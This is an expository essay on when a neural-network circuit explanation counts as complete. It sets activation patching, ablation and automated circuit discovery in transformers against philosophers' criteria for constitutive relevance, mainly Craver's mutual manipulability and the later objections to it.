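# When is a circuit explanation complete? Criteria from the philosophy of mechanism, tested on published circuits

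## Circuits, interventions and mechanisms: the background

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's internal parts, and the connections between them, that researchers think produces one of the network's behaviours. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that aims to explain how a trained network computes its outputs, not just which outputs go with which inputs. Philosophers of science also study how a thing's parts explain its behaviour, mostly in cells, brains and molecules. Much of their work asks when a part belongs to the mechanism behind a behaviour and when it merely accompanies it, a question that circuit research also faces. Whether a circuit explanation is complete depends on the answer, because nobody can check that an explanation includes every part of a mechanism without knowing what makes something part of it.

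### Inside a transformer

Most circuit research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In between, each position in the text has a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding of the token at that position, a learned vector that stands for it. Every layer adds to the stream twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two additions for layer ℓ like this, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

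h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h is the residual stream, Attn is the layer's attention module, and MLP is its multi-layer perceptron block. Unrolling the recursion shows that the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore speak of the contribution of a single component.

An attention module consists of several parallel attention heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every position from the stream. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the second position's value the head copies to the first. Heads therefore move information between positions. An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Much of the retrieval of stored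 facts seems to happen in these blocks. All components read from the same stream and write back to it, so a head in the ninth layer can use what a head in the second layer wrote, even though there is no dedicated connection between them.

### Circuits and how researchers find them

A network's computation can be drawn as a graph, with each component as a node and each route by which one component's output reaches another as an arrow. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on some task. They acknowledge that what counts as the circuit therefore depends on how one draws the graph, selects the arrows and measures the recovery. Some researchers use finer nodes than whole heads and MLP blocks, namely features,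 which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept a person can recognise. They usually get these features by replacing the MLP blocks with a more readable approximation, so the circuit they find is strictly a circuit in the substitute model.

The induction circuit is a good small example. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model with this circuit predicts C. In a transformer with two layers and no MLP blocks, the circuit consists of two kinds of head. A previous-token head in the first layer writes into each position which token came just before it, so the position of C records that B preceded it. In the second layer, an induction head at the final B matches B to that record, attends to C and raises the logit of C. The induction head could not do this without the earlier head's record, so a list of the two heads would not explain the prediction unless it included the fact that one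 reads what the other wrote.

Researchers found the early circuits by hand. They picked a behaviour and prompts that elicit it, decided how finely to divide the network, and located the components that mattered. They then worked out what each component did and tested the result, going back a step whenever something failed. Wang and colleagues used this method to find the best-known circuit in a language model, which GPT-2 small (a 2019 model) uses to identify who receives the object in sentences like "John gave a book to Mary".

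Automated methods followed, including ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each arrow, it replaces the value the arrow carries with the value from a different input, and deletes the arrow if the performance measure changes by less than a set threshold. The remaining arrows form the circuit. The method needs a separate run of the model for every arrow it tests, and its result depends on the threshold and the order of the tests. *Attribution Patching*, by Nanda, presents a faster alternative that estimates the effects of activation patching instead of measuring them. The version for arrows multiplies the difference between an arrow's values on two inputs by the gradient of the performance measure with respect to that value. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass to score every arrow in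 the network. The scores are linear approximations, which can be wrong where components interact. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which arrows or nodes the model can do without. These tend to find sparser circuits, but Barez and colleagues note that the optimisation introduces its own randomness.

### Activation patching

Circuit research relies on interventions because a network may not use all the information its activations contain. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property of the input off these activations, but its success shows only that the information is there. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the pond represents the word.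 To find out what a component contributes, researchers have to change it and see what happens. The simplest way is ablation, which disables the component, much as a lesion disables part of a brain. Activation patching is more selective and replaces the component's value with the one it would have had on a different input.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

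1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris", and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation of one component with the stored value from the clean run.

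If the output now shifts towards "Paris", the component carries something that matters to the answer.

The usual measure of the shift is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose that in the clean run the two logits are 15 and 11, a difference of 4. In the corrupted run they are 10 and 12, a difference of −2. In the patched run they are 12.5 and 11.5, a difference of 1. The patch has moved the difference by 3 of the 6 that separate the corrupted run from the clean one, so its normalised effect is 3/6, or 0.5. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 4 makes "Paris" about 55 times as probable as "Rome" (e⁴ ≈ 55), while a difference of −2 makes "Rome" about seven times as probable as "Paris".

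The choice of measure partly determines what we are explaining. Zhang and Nanda found that using the probability of the right answer, here "Paris", can miss components that work against that answer, which the logit difference picks up. But the logit difference misses any component that raises the logits of all city names by the same amount, even though the model might not have answered with a city at all without it.

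The choice of prompts has the same effect, because patching reveals only components whose state differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts reveals components that deal with which leader it is. It cannot reveal components that detect that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because both are true of each prompt.

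### Noising, denoising and what they test

The three runs above patch clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. This tests whether a component's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component's clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can identify different parts of the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit in which a component C becomes active only if both A and B are active. Noising any one of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising A or B alone has no effect, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If C instead needs just one of A and B, denoising finds all three components, while noising finds only C, because when either A or B is noised the other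 still activates C. Real transformers contain both arrangements, so a researcher who uses only noising or only denoising will miss components in one of them.

A component that denoising shows to be "sufficient" may be sufficient only given an activation that the rest of the circuit helped to produce. In another of their toy cases, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer, which responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but this does not show that the neuron produces the answer by itself, because its stored clean value already contains the effects of the head and everything else upstream in the clean run.

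Researchers use path patching to see how components connect. It changes what one component passes to one other component and leaves its remaining outputs alone. This can show whether component A affects the output only through component B, or affects it directly while B also takes input from A and boosts or dampens the result. Ordinary patching of whole components cannot distinguish these two structures.

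*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out another limit of patching: whichever direction is chosen, a clean value may not fit into a corrupted context. It recommends combining patching with other interventions, prompts held back from the search, and control patches of unrelated states.

### What to put in a component's place

Every ablation replaces a component's output with another value, because the network still has to compute with some number. The common methods differ in which value they use.

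| Intervention | Replacement value | Run that receives it | What the experimenter looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Clean | What breaks the behaviour |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over a dataset | Clean | What breaks the behaviour |
| Resample ablation (noising) | The component's value on another input | Clean | What breaks the behaviour |
| Denoising | The component's value on the clean input | Corrupted | What restores the behaviour |

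Zero is an arbitrary replacement value for an activation. If a head's output is normally far from zero, setting it to zero still sends the later layers a signal, and one they may never have received in training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers, warns that zero ablation takes a network outside its normal range by construction. Replacing the activation with its average is slightly more principled, and using its value from another real input tends to keep the network closer to normal operation.

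The way the corrupted run is produced can change the results. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the key word for a similar one with adding random noise to its embedding. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the MLP layers around the sixteenth look like the place where the model recalls facts. Swapping words produced no clear peak there, and across the variations they tested, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under swapping. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the two methods flagged different sets of heads as important, and under two of the three measures, noise made a head that earlier work had found helpful look harmful. Zhang and Nanda favour the explanation that noise pushes later components into states outside their normal range. Both models date from 2019, but this explanation does not obviously depend on a model's size or age. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation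 For Interpretability*, still found no consensus on best practice, and Makou and colleagues (2026) warn that the choice of method may change which circuit a search returns.

### Mechanism and phenomenon

Philosophers known as the new mechanists began to define "mechanism" in the 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects the main proposals. In 1996, Stuart Glennan defined the mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces it through the interaction of parts according to direct causal laws. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms in 2000 as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a set-up condition and a termination condition. In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its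 parts, their operations and their organisation. Many authors have since settled on a minimal definition, which requires neither regularity nor a function. On this definition, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for it.

"Responsible for" is the most important term in that definition, and philosophers interpret it more or less strictly. The other terms apply to networks without much trouble. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies them to image classifiers. The entities are neurons, filters and layers, the activities are the operations they perform, an incoming image is part of the set-up, and the final class probabilities are the termination. The same reading extends easily to a language model, where the heads and MLP blocks are the entities, copying and transforming information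 are the activities, and the organisation lies in which component reads what another has written.

The phenomenon is the behaviour to be explained, and it has to be specified before the mechanism. Every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, a truism sometimes called Glennan's Law, and what belongs to the mechanism depends only on relevance to that phenomenon. For a circuit, the phenomenon has to include the inputs, the outputs and the measure applied to them. Preferring "Paris" to "Rome" after a mention of the Eiffel Tower is a different phenomenon from preferring "Paris" to every other token in the vocabulary, and the second may well have a larger mechanism.

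In 1984, Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of explanation for why a phenomenon occurs. An etiological explanation gives the causal history of an event, while a constitutive explanation describes what underlies it. For example, a balloon expands because somebody heated it, which is an etiological explanation. It also expands because the gas molecules inside it move faster and strike the walls harder, which is a constitutive explanation because the gas consists of those molecules. For a language model, the training data and the prompt belong to the causal history of an answer. A circuit is an attempt at a constitutive explanation.

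In a network, causing the output is easy to confuse with being part of the mechanism, because a head's activity comes before the final logits and helps cause them. But the phenomenon is the whole process from prompt to logits, not just the logits, and the head's activity is part of that process. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats components as mediators, or intermediate links between an input and an output. It measures a mediator's importance by its indirect effect, which is the value of the performance measure in a normal run minus its value when the experimenter sets the mediator to something else. Patching experiments estimate quantities of this kind, which relate a component to the output. To conclude that the component is part of the mechanism, we also need a premise about what makes something part of a mechanism.

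### Parts, correlates and conditions

Several philosophers have argued that interpretability researchers seek mechanistic explanations in this sense. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, hold that sufficiently complex AI systems need to be studied with the discovery strategies of the life sciences, by breaking the behaviour down into sub-functions, assigning these to parts, and then putting the system back together to test the account. Their main case, which Rabiza also uses, is a circuit for detecting curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. One of the researchers who studied it set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the proposed algorithm, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic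 Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think the technical notion of mechanism is what makes the field "mechanistic", though they deny that a network has a single correct division into parts. These arguments make it fair to hold circuits to the philosophers' standards, but they do not establish that any particular circuit meets them.

The hard part of the standard is deciding which components belong to the mechanism. Some components merely correlate with a behaviour. Others may be side effects. For example, a head might read off the model's choice of "Paris" and store it for use later in the text, without influencing the choice. Interventions can often expose both kinds, since altering such a component doesn't change the answer. Background conditions are harder to tell apart from the mechanism. In GPT-2, the first MLP block strongly affects the output whatever the task, so Zhang and Nanda set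 aside the large effects in the first three layers when looking for where the model recalls facts. Disrupting that block will probably impair the Eiffel Tower answer, along with much else. The resulting drop in the logit difference wouldn't show whether the block is part of the mechanism for recalling where the Eiffel Tower stands or only something the model needs for every task.

Philosophers call the relation at issue constitutive relevance. Discussions of it usually start with Craver's criterion of mutual manipulability, which requires that experimenters be able to change the behaviour by changing the part, and vice versa.

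## Mutual manipulability: Craver's criterion and its counterparts in circuit research

Craver proposed the criterion in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* to explain how neuroscientists decide which parts of a brain belong to the mechanism for a behaviour. Baumgartner and Casini illustrate it with a moving car in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), but then reject it. If the driver takes a foot off the accelerator, the engine slows and so does the car. If something outside the car adds friction, the car's motion changes and the engine has to work harder. The criterion therefore counts the engine as part of the mechanism, because changing either the engine or the car's motion changes the other. It excludes the ashtray because changing the ashtray doesn't affect the motion, and changing the motion doesn't affect the ashtray.

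### The criterion

Craver writes S for the whole system and ψ for what it does, X for a part and φ for what the part does. To call X's φ-ing constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing is to say that the part's activity belongs to the mechanism for the whole's behaviour. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), restate the 2007 criterion as three conditions that together suffice for this:

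1. X is a part of S.
2. In the conditions relevant to the explanation, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
3. In the same conditions, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Two conditionals make the second and third conditions more exact:

- **CR1 (bottom-up):** when an ideal intervention sets φ to the value φ₁, ψ takes the value f(φ₁).
- **CR2 (top-down):** when an ideal intervention sets ψ to the value ψ₁, φ takes the value g(ψ₁).

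The function f describes how the behaviour depends on the part, and g describes how the part depends on the behaviour. Neither can be constant, or there would be no change to observe.

For a language model, S is the model, X might be an attention head, φ is what the head writes to the residual stream, and ψ is a behaviour such as preferring "Paris" to "Rome" after a mention of the Eiffel Tower. Every head is trivially a part of the model, but the first condition is still needed to exclude the prompt, since changing the prompt changes the answer just as changing a head does. The other two conditions require only a single change that carries over in each direction, and the criterion sets no minimum size for the effect.

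### What makes an intervention ideal

CR1 and CR2 borrow the notion of an ideal intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, which holds, roughly, that one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. But a careless intervention can change the outcome by some other route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of an experimenter who hands patients a drug that does nothing. Being treated makes the patients expect to get better, and they recover faster. Taking the drug is then correlated with recovery, even though the experimenter chose who took it and the drug caused none of the recovery.

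The entry lists four requirements that rule such cases out. Suppose an intervention I sets a variable X, and we want to know whether X affects an outcome Y:

1. I is the only cause of X's value, so whatever used to determine X no longer does.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. I is not itself an effect of something that influences Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves Y's other causes as they were, except for those on the route from I through X to Y.

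The drug trial violates the second requirement. Woodward's 2003 definition, which Baumgartner and Gebharter quote in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, is a little stricter about the third. It requires I to be statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by another route, so any dependence violates the requirement, whatever its source.

Neuroscientists can rarely come close to an ideal intervention, because a drug or an electrode usually affects neighbouring tissue too. Circuit researchers can come closer by overwriting one head's output. This fixes the output regardless of what the head computed and changes nothing else directly, so any change in the logits must have come through that head. Adding noise to the embedding of "Eiffel", however, is not an ideal intervention on any particular head, because the noise reaches the logits through every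 component that reads the word.

All of this concerns CR1. CR2 requires an ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its own parts, and it is much more doubtful that anyone can perform one. This doubt eventually led Craver to revise the criterion.

### Three experiments on brains and on networks

The criterion grew out of a classification of experiments. In *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (2002), Craver distinguished activation, interference and additive strategies. By 2007 his three types were interference, stimulation and activation experiments. Craver and his co-authors explain them with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. ALML is one of the neurons that detect the touch.

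In an interference experiment, the researcher removes or silences ALML, taps the worm's head and sees whether the worm still reverses. The counterpart in a network is ablation, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares directly to the study of brain lesions. The match is imperfect because, as Mechanistic Validity's guide to evaluating circuit claims, *The Neuroscience Lens*, points out, an ablated model has no chance to adjust to the missing component. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from the suddenness of the loss, and a large effect does not show that the component is irreplaceable.

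A stimulation experiment injects current into ALML without touching the worm's head, to see whether the worm reverses anyway. Denoising similarly puts one component into its clean state while the prompt stays corrupted. Steering is another counterpart, in which the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the model's activations to shift its behaviour in some direction. Mechanistic Validity counts both denoising and steering as stimulation and criticises most interpretability papers for reporting only ablation.

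The activation experiment instead intervenes on the behaviour and measures the component. The researcher taps the worm's head and records from ALML while the worm reverses. In the 2007 book, Craver says that researchers intervene on a system's behaviour by providing the conditions under which it regularly occurs. For a language model, this means running a prompt that elicits the behaviour and reading the activations, then repeating this with a control prompt that does not elicit it. This is by far the easiest of the three experiments to do on a network, because every activation can be read.

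In an activation experiment, the experimenter intervenes on the input, so Craver and his co-authors call it a half-truth when scientists dismiss these experiments, as they often do, as merely correlational. If ALML fires whenever someone taps the head and stays quiet otherwise, the tap is driving ALML. But the experiment cannot establish that ALML drives the reversal, and a probe has the same limitation.

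Craver's 2007 criterion requires evidence from both directions, but either interference or stimulation can serve as the bottom-up half. An early study that Millière and Buckner describe comes close to meeting it. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to find the activations associated with whether a verb should be singular or plural, then modified those activations to improve the model's performance on verb agreement. The probe supplied the recording and the modification supplied the stimulation, so the study has both halves of the evidence. However, the researchers were not applying Craver's criterion, and they found a pattern of activation rather than a circuit.

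Craver also mentions a fourth type, the deprivation experiment, in which the researcher prevents the whole system's behaviour and looks for changes in the parts. He sets it aside as too rare in neuroscience to matter. The top-down test that Mechanistic Validity prefers is similar. The researcher trains the behaviour out of the model, then checks whether the component has changed.

### A network small enough to check by hand

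An invented network shows how the experiments sort components. It has one input x, which is either 0 or 1, three components and one output y:

- A = x
- B = x, and nothing reads B
- C = 1, whatever the input
- y = A AND C, so y is 1 only if A and C are both 1

The phenomenon is that y comes on when x does. A carries the signal. B copies the same signal but has no effect on the output, so it only correlates with the behaviour. C is a standing condition, which means that the output depends on it but it never changes in normal operation.

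| Component | Interference: x = 1, set the component to 0 | Stimulation: x = 0, set the component to 1 | Activation: switch x from 0 to 1 and record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | y drops from 1 to 0 | y rises from 0 to 1 | A goes from 0 to 1 |
| B | y stays at 1 | y stays at 0 | B goes from 0 to 1 |
| C | y drops from 1 to 0 | y stays at 0 | C stays at 1 |

A passes every test, so it is constitutively relevant. B passes only the top-down test. C passes the bottom-up test, because interfering with it changes the output, but fails the top-down test. Stimulating C has no effect because it is already on.

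B shows why it matters whether a variable is set or observed. Suppose x is 1 half the time. When we observe that B is 1, y is always 1 too, so P(y = 1 | B = 1) = 1. But if we set B to 1, y is still 1 only half the time. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(y = 1 | do(B = 1)) = 0.5. For A, both probabilities are 1.

The result for C depends on the type of ablation. The table uses zero ablation. Mean ablation would replace C with its average, and resample ablation would replace it with its value on another input. Both values are 1, which C already equals, so neither method would change anything. A researcher who used only these two methods would find that C failed in both directions and might think it was useless, although the network cannot produce its behaviour without it. Interpretability researchers prefer mean and resample ablation because they keep a network close to its normal range, but both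 methods miss components like C.

### What counts as irrelevant

Craver gives a separate condition for leaving a component out. It is sufficient to show that one cannot change the behaviour by changing the component *and* that one cannot change the component by changing the behaviour. If the toy network had a fourth component, D, that was always 1 and that nothing read, D would fail both tests, like the ashtray, and so be irrelevant. B and C each pass only one test, so they meet neither the condition for relevance nor the condition for irrelevance. Craver and his co-authors accept this and say that constitutive relevance is indeterminate in such cases.

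This result is odd, because B contributes nothing to the output. It also conflicts with how Craver treats a similar real case. When a person performs a cognitive task, blood flow increases in the brain areas involved, and brain scanners use this increase to detect activity. In a passage from his 2007 book, quoted by Baumgartner and Casini in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), Craver says the blood-flow changes are not part of the mechanism for the task, because preventing them would not stop the person from performing it.

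The changes fail only CR1. They pass the top-down test because starting the task causes them, which is why anyone might mistake them for part of the mechanism. By the condition quoted above, their status should be undecided. Craver rules them out anyway, and says more generally that one can exclude mere correlates by requiring that the experiment satisfy CR1. That rule also excludes B.

### Is the criterion only sufficient, or also necessary?

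Philosophers have argued over this mismatch for years, and a little logic makes the disagreement easier to follow. Let R mean that the component is constitutively relevant, Up that changing the component changes the behaviour, and Down that changing the behaviour changes the component. Everybody agrees that the 2007 criterion includes

(1) (Up and Down) → R

In their 2017 paper, Baumgartner and Casini argued that Craver's remark about irrelevance completes the definition. Craver and his co-authors represent their reading as

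(2) not (Up and Down) → not R

Together, (1) and (2) make mutual manipulability both sufficient and necessary: a component is relevant if and only if it passes in both directions. Baumgartner and Gebharter had already written the criterion out as an "if and only if", and Mechanistic Validity states it that way for circuits. But Craver and his co-authors reply that the critics have put the negation in the wrong place. What the book says is

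(2C) (not Up and not Down) → not R

(2C) is much weaker than (2), because it excludes only components that fail both tests, while (2) excludes any component that fails either. They also point out that the book repeatedly calls the criterion sufficient, never uses "only if", and gives counterexamples to show that it is not necessary.

They are right about the wording. The sentence about irrelevance joins two separate failures with "and". In their 2025 paper, Baumgartner and Casini observe that (2C) still yields a necessary condition, since it is equivalent to R → (Up or Down), so every relevant component must pass at least one of the tests. This is correct, but it is much weaker than requiring every relevant component to pass both. In a footnote they go further and read the sentence as saying that failing mutual manipulability is enough for irrelevance. That is (2) again, and the sentence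 does not say it.

Their better argument is based on how Craver uses the criterion. In the book, he aims to distinguish the components of a mechanism from correlates, sterile effects and background conditions, and he judges explanations by whether they describe all and only the relevant components. Harinen, in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014), also takes the criterion's aim to be picking out "all and only" those components. A merely sufficient condition cannot do this, because failing it doesn't rule a candidate out. Yet Craver rejects some candidates, including the blood-flow changes, for failing a single test.

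Still, the blood-flow case does not require the full "if and only if". It requires only that the bottom-up test be necessary:

(2U) not Up → not R

Nothing in the example suggests that a component must also pass the top-down test. Combining (1) with (2U) gives a third reading, which neither side defends, but which fits Craver's handling of correlates better than (2C) does and claims less than (2). The readings differ on the toy network as follows:

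| Component | Craver's wording: (1) and (2C) | Bottom-up test necessary: (1) and (2U) | Both tests necessary: (1) and (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, carries the signal | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| B, mere correlate | Undecided | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| C, standing condition | Undecided | Undecided | Irrelevant |
| D, constant and unread | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

It may be reasonable to leave C undecided, since Craver's verdicts on such cases have changed. In 2007 he did not count a beating heart as a component of the mechanism by which people complete a word from its first few letters, although nobody could do it without one. In 2021 he and his co-authors counted a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns, as a component of the mechanism that converts pedalling into motion. Pedalling does not change the bracket, just as x does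 not change C. They add that every mechanism relies on stable structures like this, which fail top-down tests because the mechanism works only if they stay the same.

The third reading has its own problem with backups. If a second component takes over whenever the first one fails, removing the first changes nothing, so (2U) would seem to exclude a component that normally performs the task. Baumgartner and Gebharter note that Craver's approach assumes that experimenters cancel out compensating responses, with further interventions if necessary. (2U) is defensible under that assumption, but a single ablation is then not enough to exclude a component.

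### A head left out of a circuit

Craver's criterion can be extended to attention heads, though he did not design it for them. Suppose researchers publish a circuit for the preference for "Paris" over "Rome" and leave out a head because ablating it did not affect the logit difference. Whether they are entitled to say that the head is not part of the mechanism depends largely on which reading of the criterion they adopt.

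On Craver's wording, researchers can almost never show that a head is irrelevant to a behaviour. Even if removing the head leaves the behaviour unchanged, they would also have to show that the head does the same thing whether or not the behaviour occurs, and hardly any head does. A head working at the end of the prompt gives at least a little attention to every earlier position available to it, because softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum in the prompt will therefore almost certainly change the head's output, if only slightly. The top-down test has no minimum effect size, so the head passes it and its status remains undecided. The same is true of nearly every other head outside the circuit. Researchers could try to fix this by setting a threshold below which a change doesn't count, but the threshold would be their own addition to the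 criterion.

If the bottom-up test is necessary, a head that makes no difference to the behaviour is not part of the circuit, however much its activity varies with the prompt. Craver treated blood flow the same way. Automated circuit discovery already works roughly like this. ACDC deletes any arrow whose replacement barely changes the performance measure, without checking whether the arrow's value changes when the behaviour does.

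But one replacement is weak evidence that no intervention would make a difference. Baumgartner and Gebharter stress that one successful intervention shows that manipulation is possible, but showing that it is impossible takes either a long run of failures or an argument from theory. The toy network allows an argument from theory, because its wiring shows that nothing reads B. Real transformers sometimes allow one too. For example, what a head in the last layer writes at an earlier position in the prompt cannot affect the prediction at the final position, because no later layer can move the information there. For most heads, no such argument is available, and researchers can say only that none of the replacements they tried had an effect.

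If both tests are necessary, the researchers would also have to exclude from the circuit some heads whose ablation destroys the behaviour. For example, a head might detect that the sentence is asking for a location, and its output might be practically the same for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Compared across those two prompts, the head looks like C, because the behaviour depends on it but its output barely changes. If the researchers instead compare the Eiffel Tower prompt with a sentence that has nothing to do with places, the head's output changes and it passes. Whether the head belongs to the mechanism then depends on which prompts stand for the absence of the behaviour, so the researchers have to fix that contrast as part of the phenomenon before they run the test.

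The choice of reading matters less for the heads inside the circuit, because on every reading a head that passes in both directions counts as a component. It matters more for the claim that the circuit is complete, because that claim is about all the heads outside it. Someone who accepts only (1) can defend including every head in the circuit and still have no grounds for saying that no other heads belong there.

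## Can one intervene on a behaviour? The objection and two successor theories

CR2, the top-down half of mutual manipulability, requires an ideal intervention on a behaviour that then changes one of the parts behind it. In 2016 Baumgartner and Gebharter argued that no such intervention is possible on any behaviour, including a network's. Philosophers have since proposed replacements for Craver's criterion, two of which would require circuit researchers to do quite different things.

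### Why no intervention on a behaviour is ideal

The argument needs four premises:

1. **Supervenience.** A behaviour cannot change unless at least one part of its mechanism changes too. The parts, however, can change without the behaviour changing.
2. **No causation between whole and part.** The behaviour does not cause its parts' activities, and they do not cause it.
3. **Ideal interventions.** An intervention on ψ with respect to φ is ideal only if every causal route from the intervention to φ passes through ψ.
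4. **CR2.** For φ to belong to the mechanism, some ideal intervention on ψ must change φ.

The first premise is easy to accept for a network. If the weights and all the activations stay the same, so do the logits, and the model cannot switch from "Rome" to "Paris". The second premise rests on the idea that a cause and its effect must be separate events. In David Lewis's example, saying a whole sentence does not cause the speaker to say its first half.

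Now suppose that an intervention I changes ψ, and that φ changes with it. The causal routes can run in three ways:

- I → ψ → φ
- I → φ → ψ
- φ ← I → ψ

The first two contain causation between a whole and its part, which the second premise forbids. In the third, I affects φ by a route that bypasses ψ, so the intervention is not ideal. If φ does not change at all, the part fails CR2. Therefore, no part of any mechanism can pass.

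Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches it. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in those cells drops, and the tissue collapses. On their analysis, the touch is a common cause of the folding and the ion release. It does not cause the ion release by way of the folding, so it only looks like a good top-down intervention on the folding. Similarly, replacing the Colosseum with the Eiffel Tower in a prompt changes both the model's preference and the output of many heads, but the change in preference does not cause the change in the heads' output.

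Baumgartner and Casini extended the argument to bottom-up interventions in 2017. If parts do not cause wholes, an intervention on a part that changes the whole must also reach the whole by a separate route, so CR1 fails along with CR2. This makes the dispute over the logic of Craver's criterion less important than it looked. Even his weaker condition for irrelevance, on which a part is irrelevant if it fails both tests, would now make every part irrelevant. Keeping only the sufficient condition for relevance avoids that absurd result, but no part ever satisfies that condition.

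Romero reached a similar result in 2015 without using supervenience. On Woodward's theory, if an ideal intervention on one thing changes another, the first causes the second. A whole that satisfied CR2 would therefore cause its own part. Leuridan, whose 2012 paper partly inspired Romero's, had instead accepted that constitutive relevance is a kind of causation running in both directions. Baumgartner and Gebharter grant that this view blocks their argument. But it implies a causal loop between the whole and each of its parts, with instant influence in both directions, which most philosophers of mechanism reject.

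Woodward proposed relaxing his definition of an intervention so that an intervention on ψ may also affect φ through the parts on which ψ supervenes. Touching the mimosa then counts as an intervention. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that such interventions lose their value as evidence, because a cause that acts on two things by separate routes will change both, whether or not either is part of the other. Philosophers call such interventions fat-handed. Krickel uses the term "fat-handedness approaches" for attempts to rescue constitutive relevance by building on them. The No De-Coupling theory grew out of one of these approaches.

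### Intervening on the input instead

Craver and colleagues agree that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its own parts. Their reply is that scientists never do. An experimenter who taps a worm's head intervenes on the event that starts the reversal, and the reversal then unfolds. They therefore treat a phenomenon ψ as a process that begins with an input, ψin, and ends with an output, ψout. The activities of the parts take place in between. This adds a fourth structure to the three above:

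I → ψin → … → φ → … → ψout

Each arrow now joins an event to a later, separate one, so the interventions can be ideal. The change also removes the need for a well-defined system S that does the behaving. Some mechanisms, such as the erosion of a riverbank, have no such system.

Their new criterion, matched interlevel experiments, has four conditions. Together they suffice to establish that φ is constitutively relevant to ψ:

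- **CR1i (bottom-up, inhibitory):** when the experimenter brings about ψin while preventing or inhibiting φ, ψout changes or fails to occur.
- **CR1e (bottom-up, excitatory):** when the experimenter stimulates φ, ψout occurs.
- **CR2\* (top-down):** when the experimenter brings about ψin and observes ψout, φ occurs too.
- **Matching:** what the experimenter stimulates or inhibits in the bottom-up experiments is the same kind of activity as what occurs in the top-down experiment, and its values fall within overlapping ranges.

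Under mutual manipulability, either bottom-up experiment could replace the other, but the new criterion requires both. Craver and colleagues admit that Matching is vague, because they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or when their ranges overlap enough.

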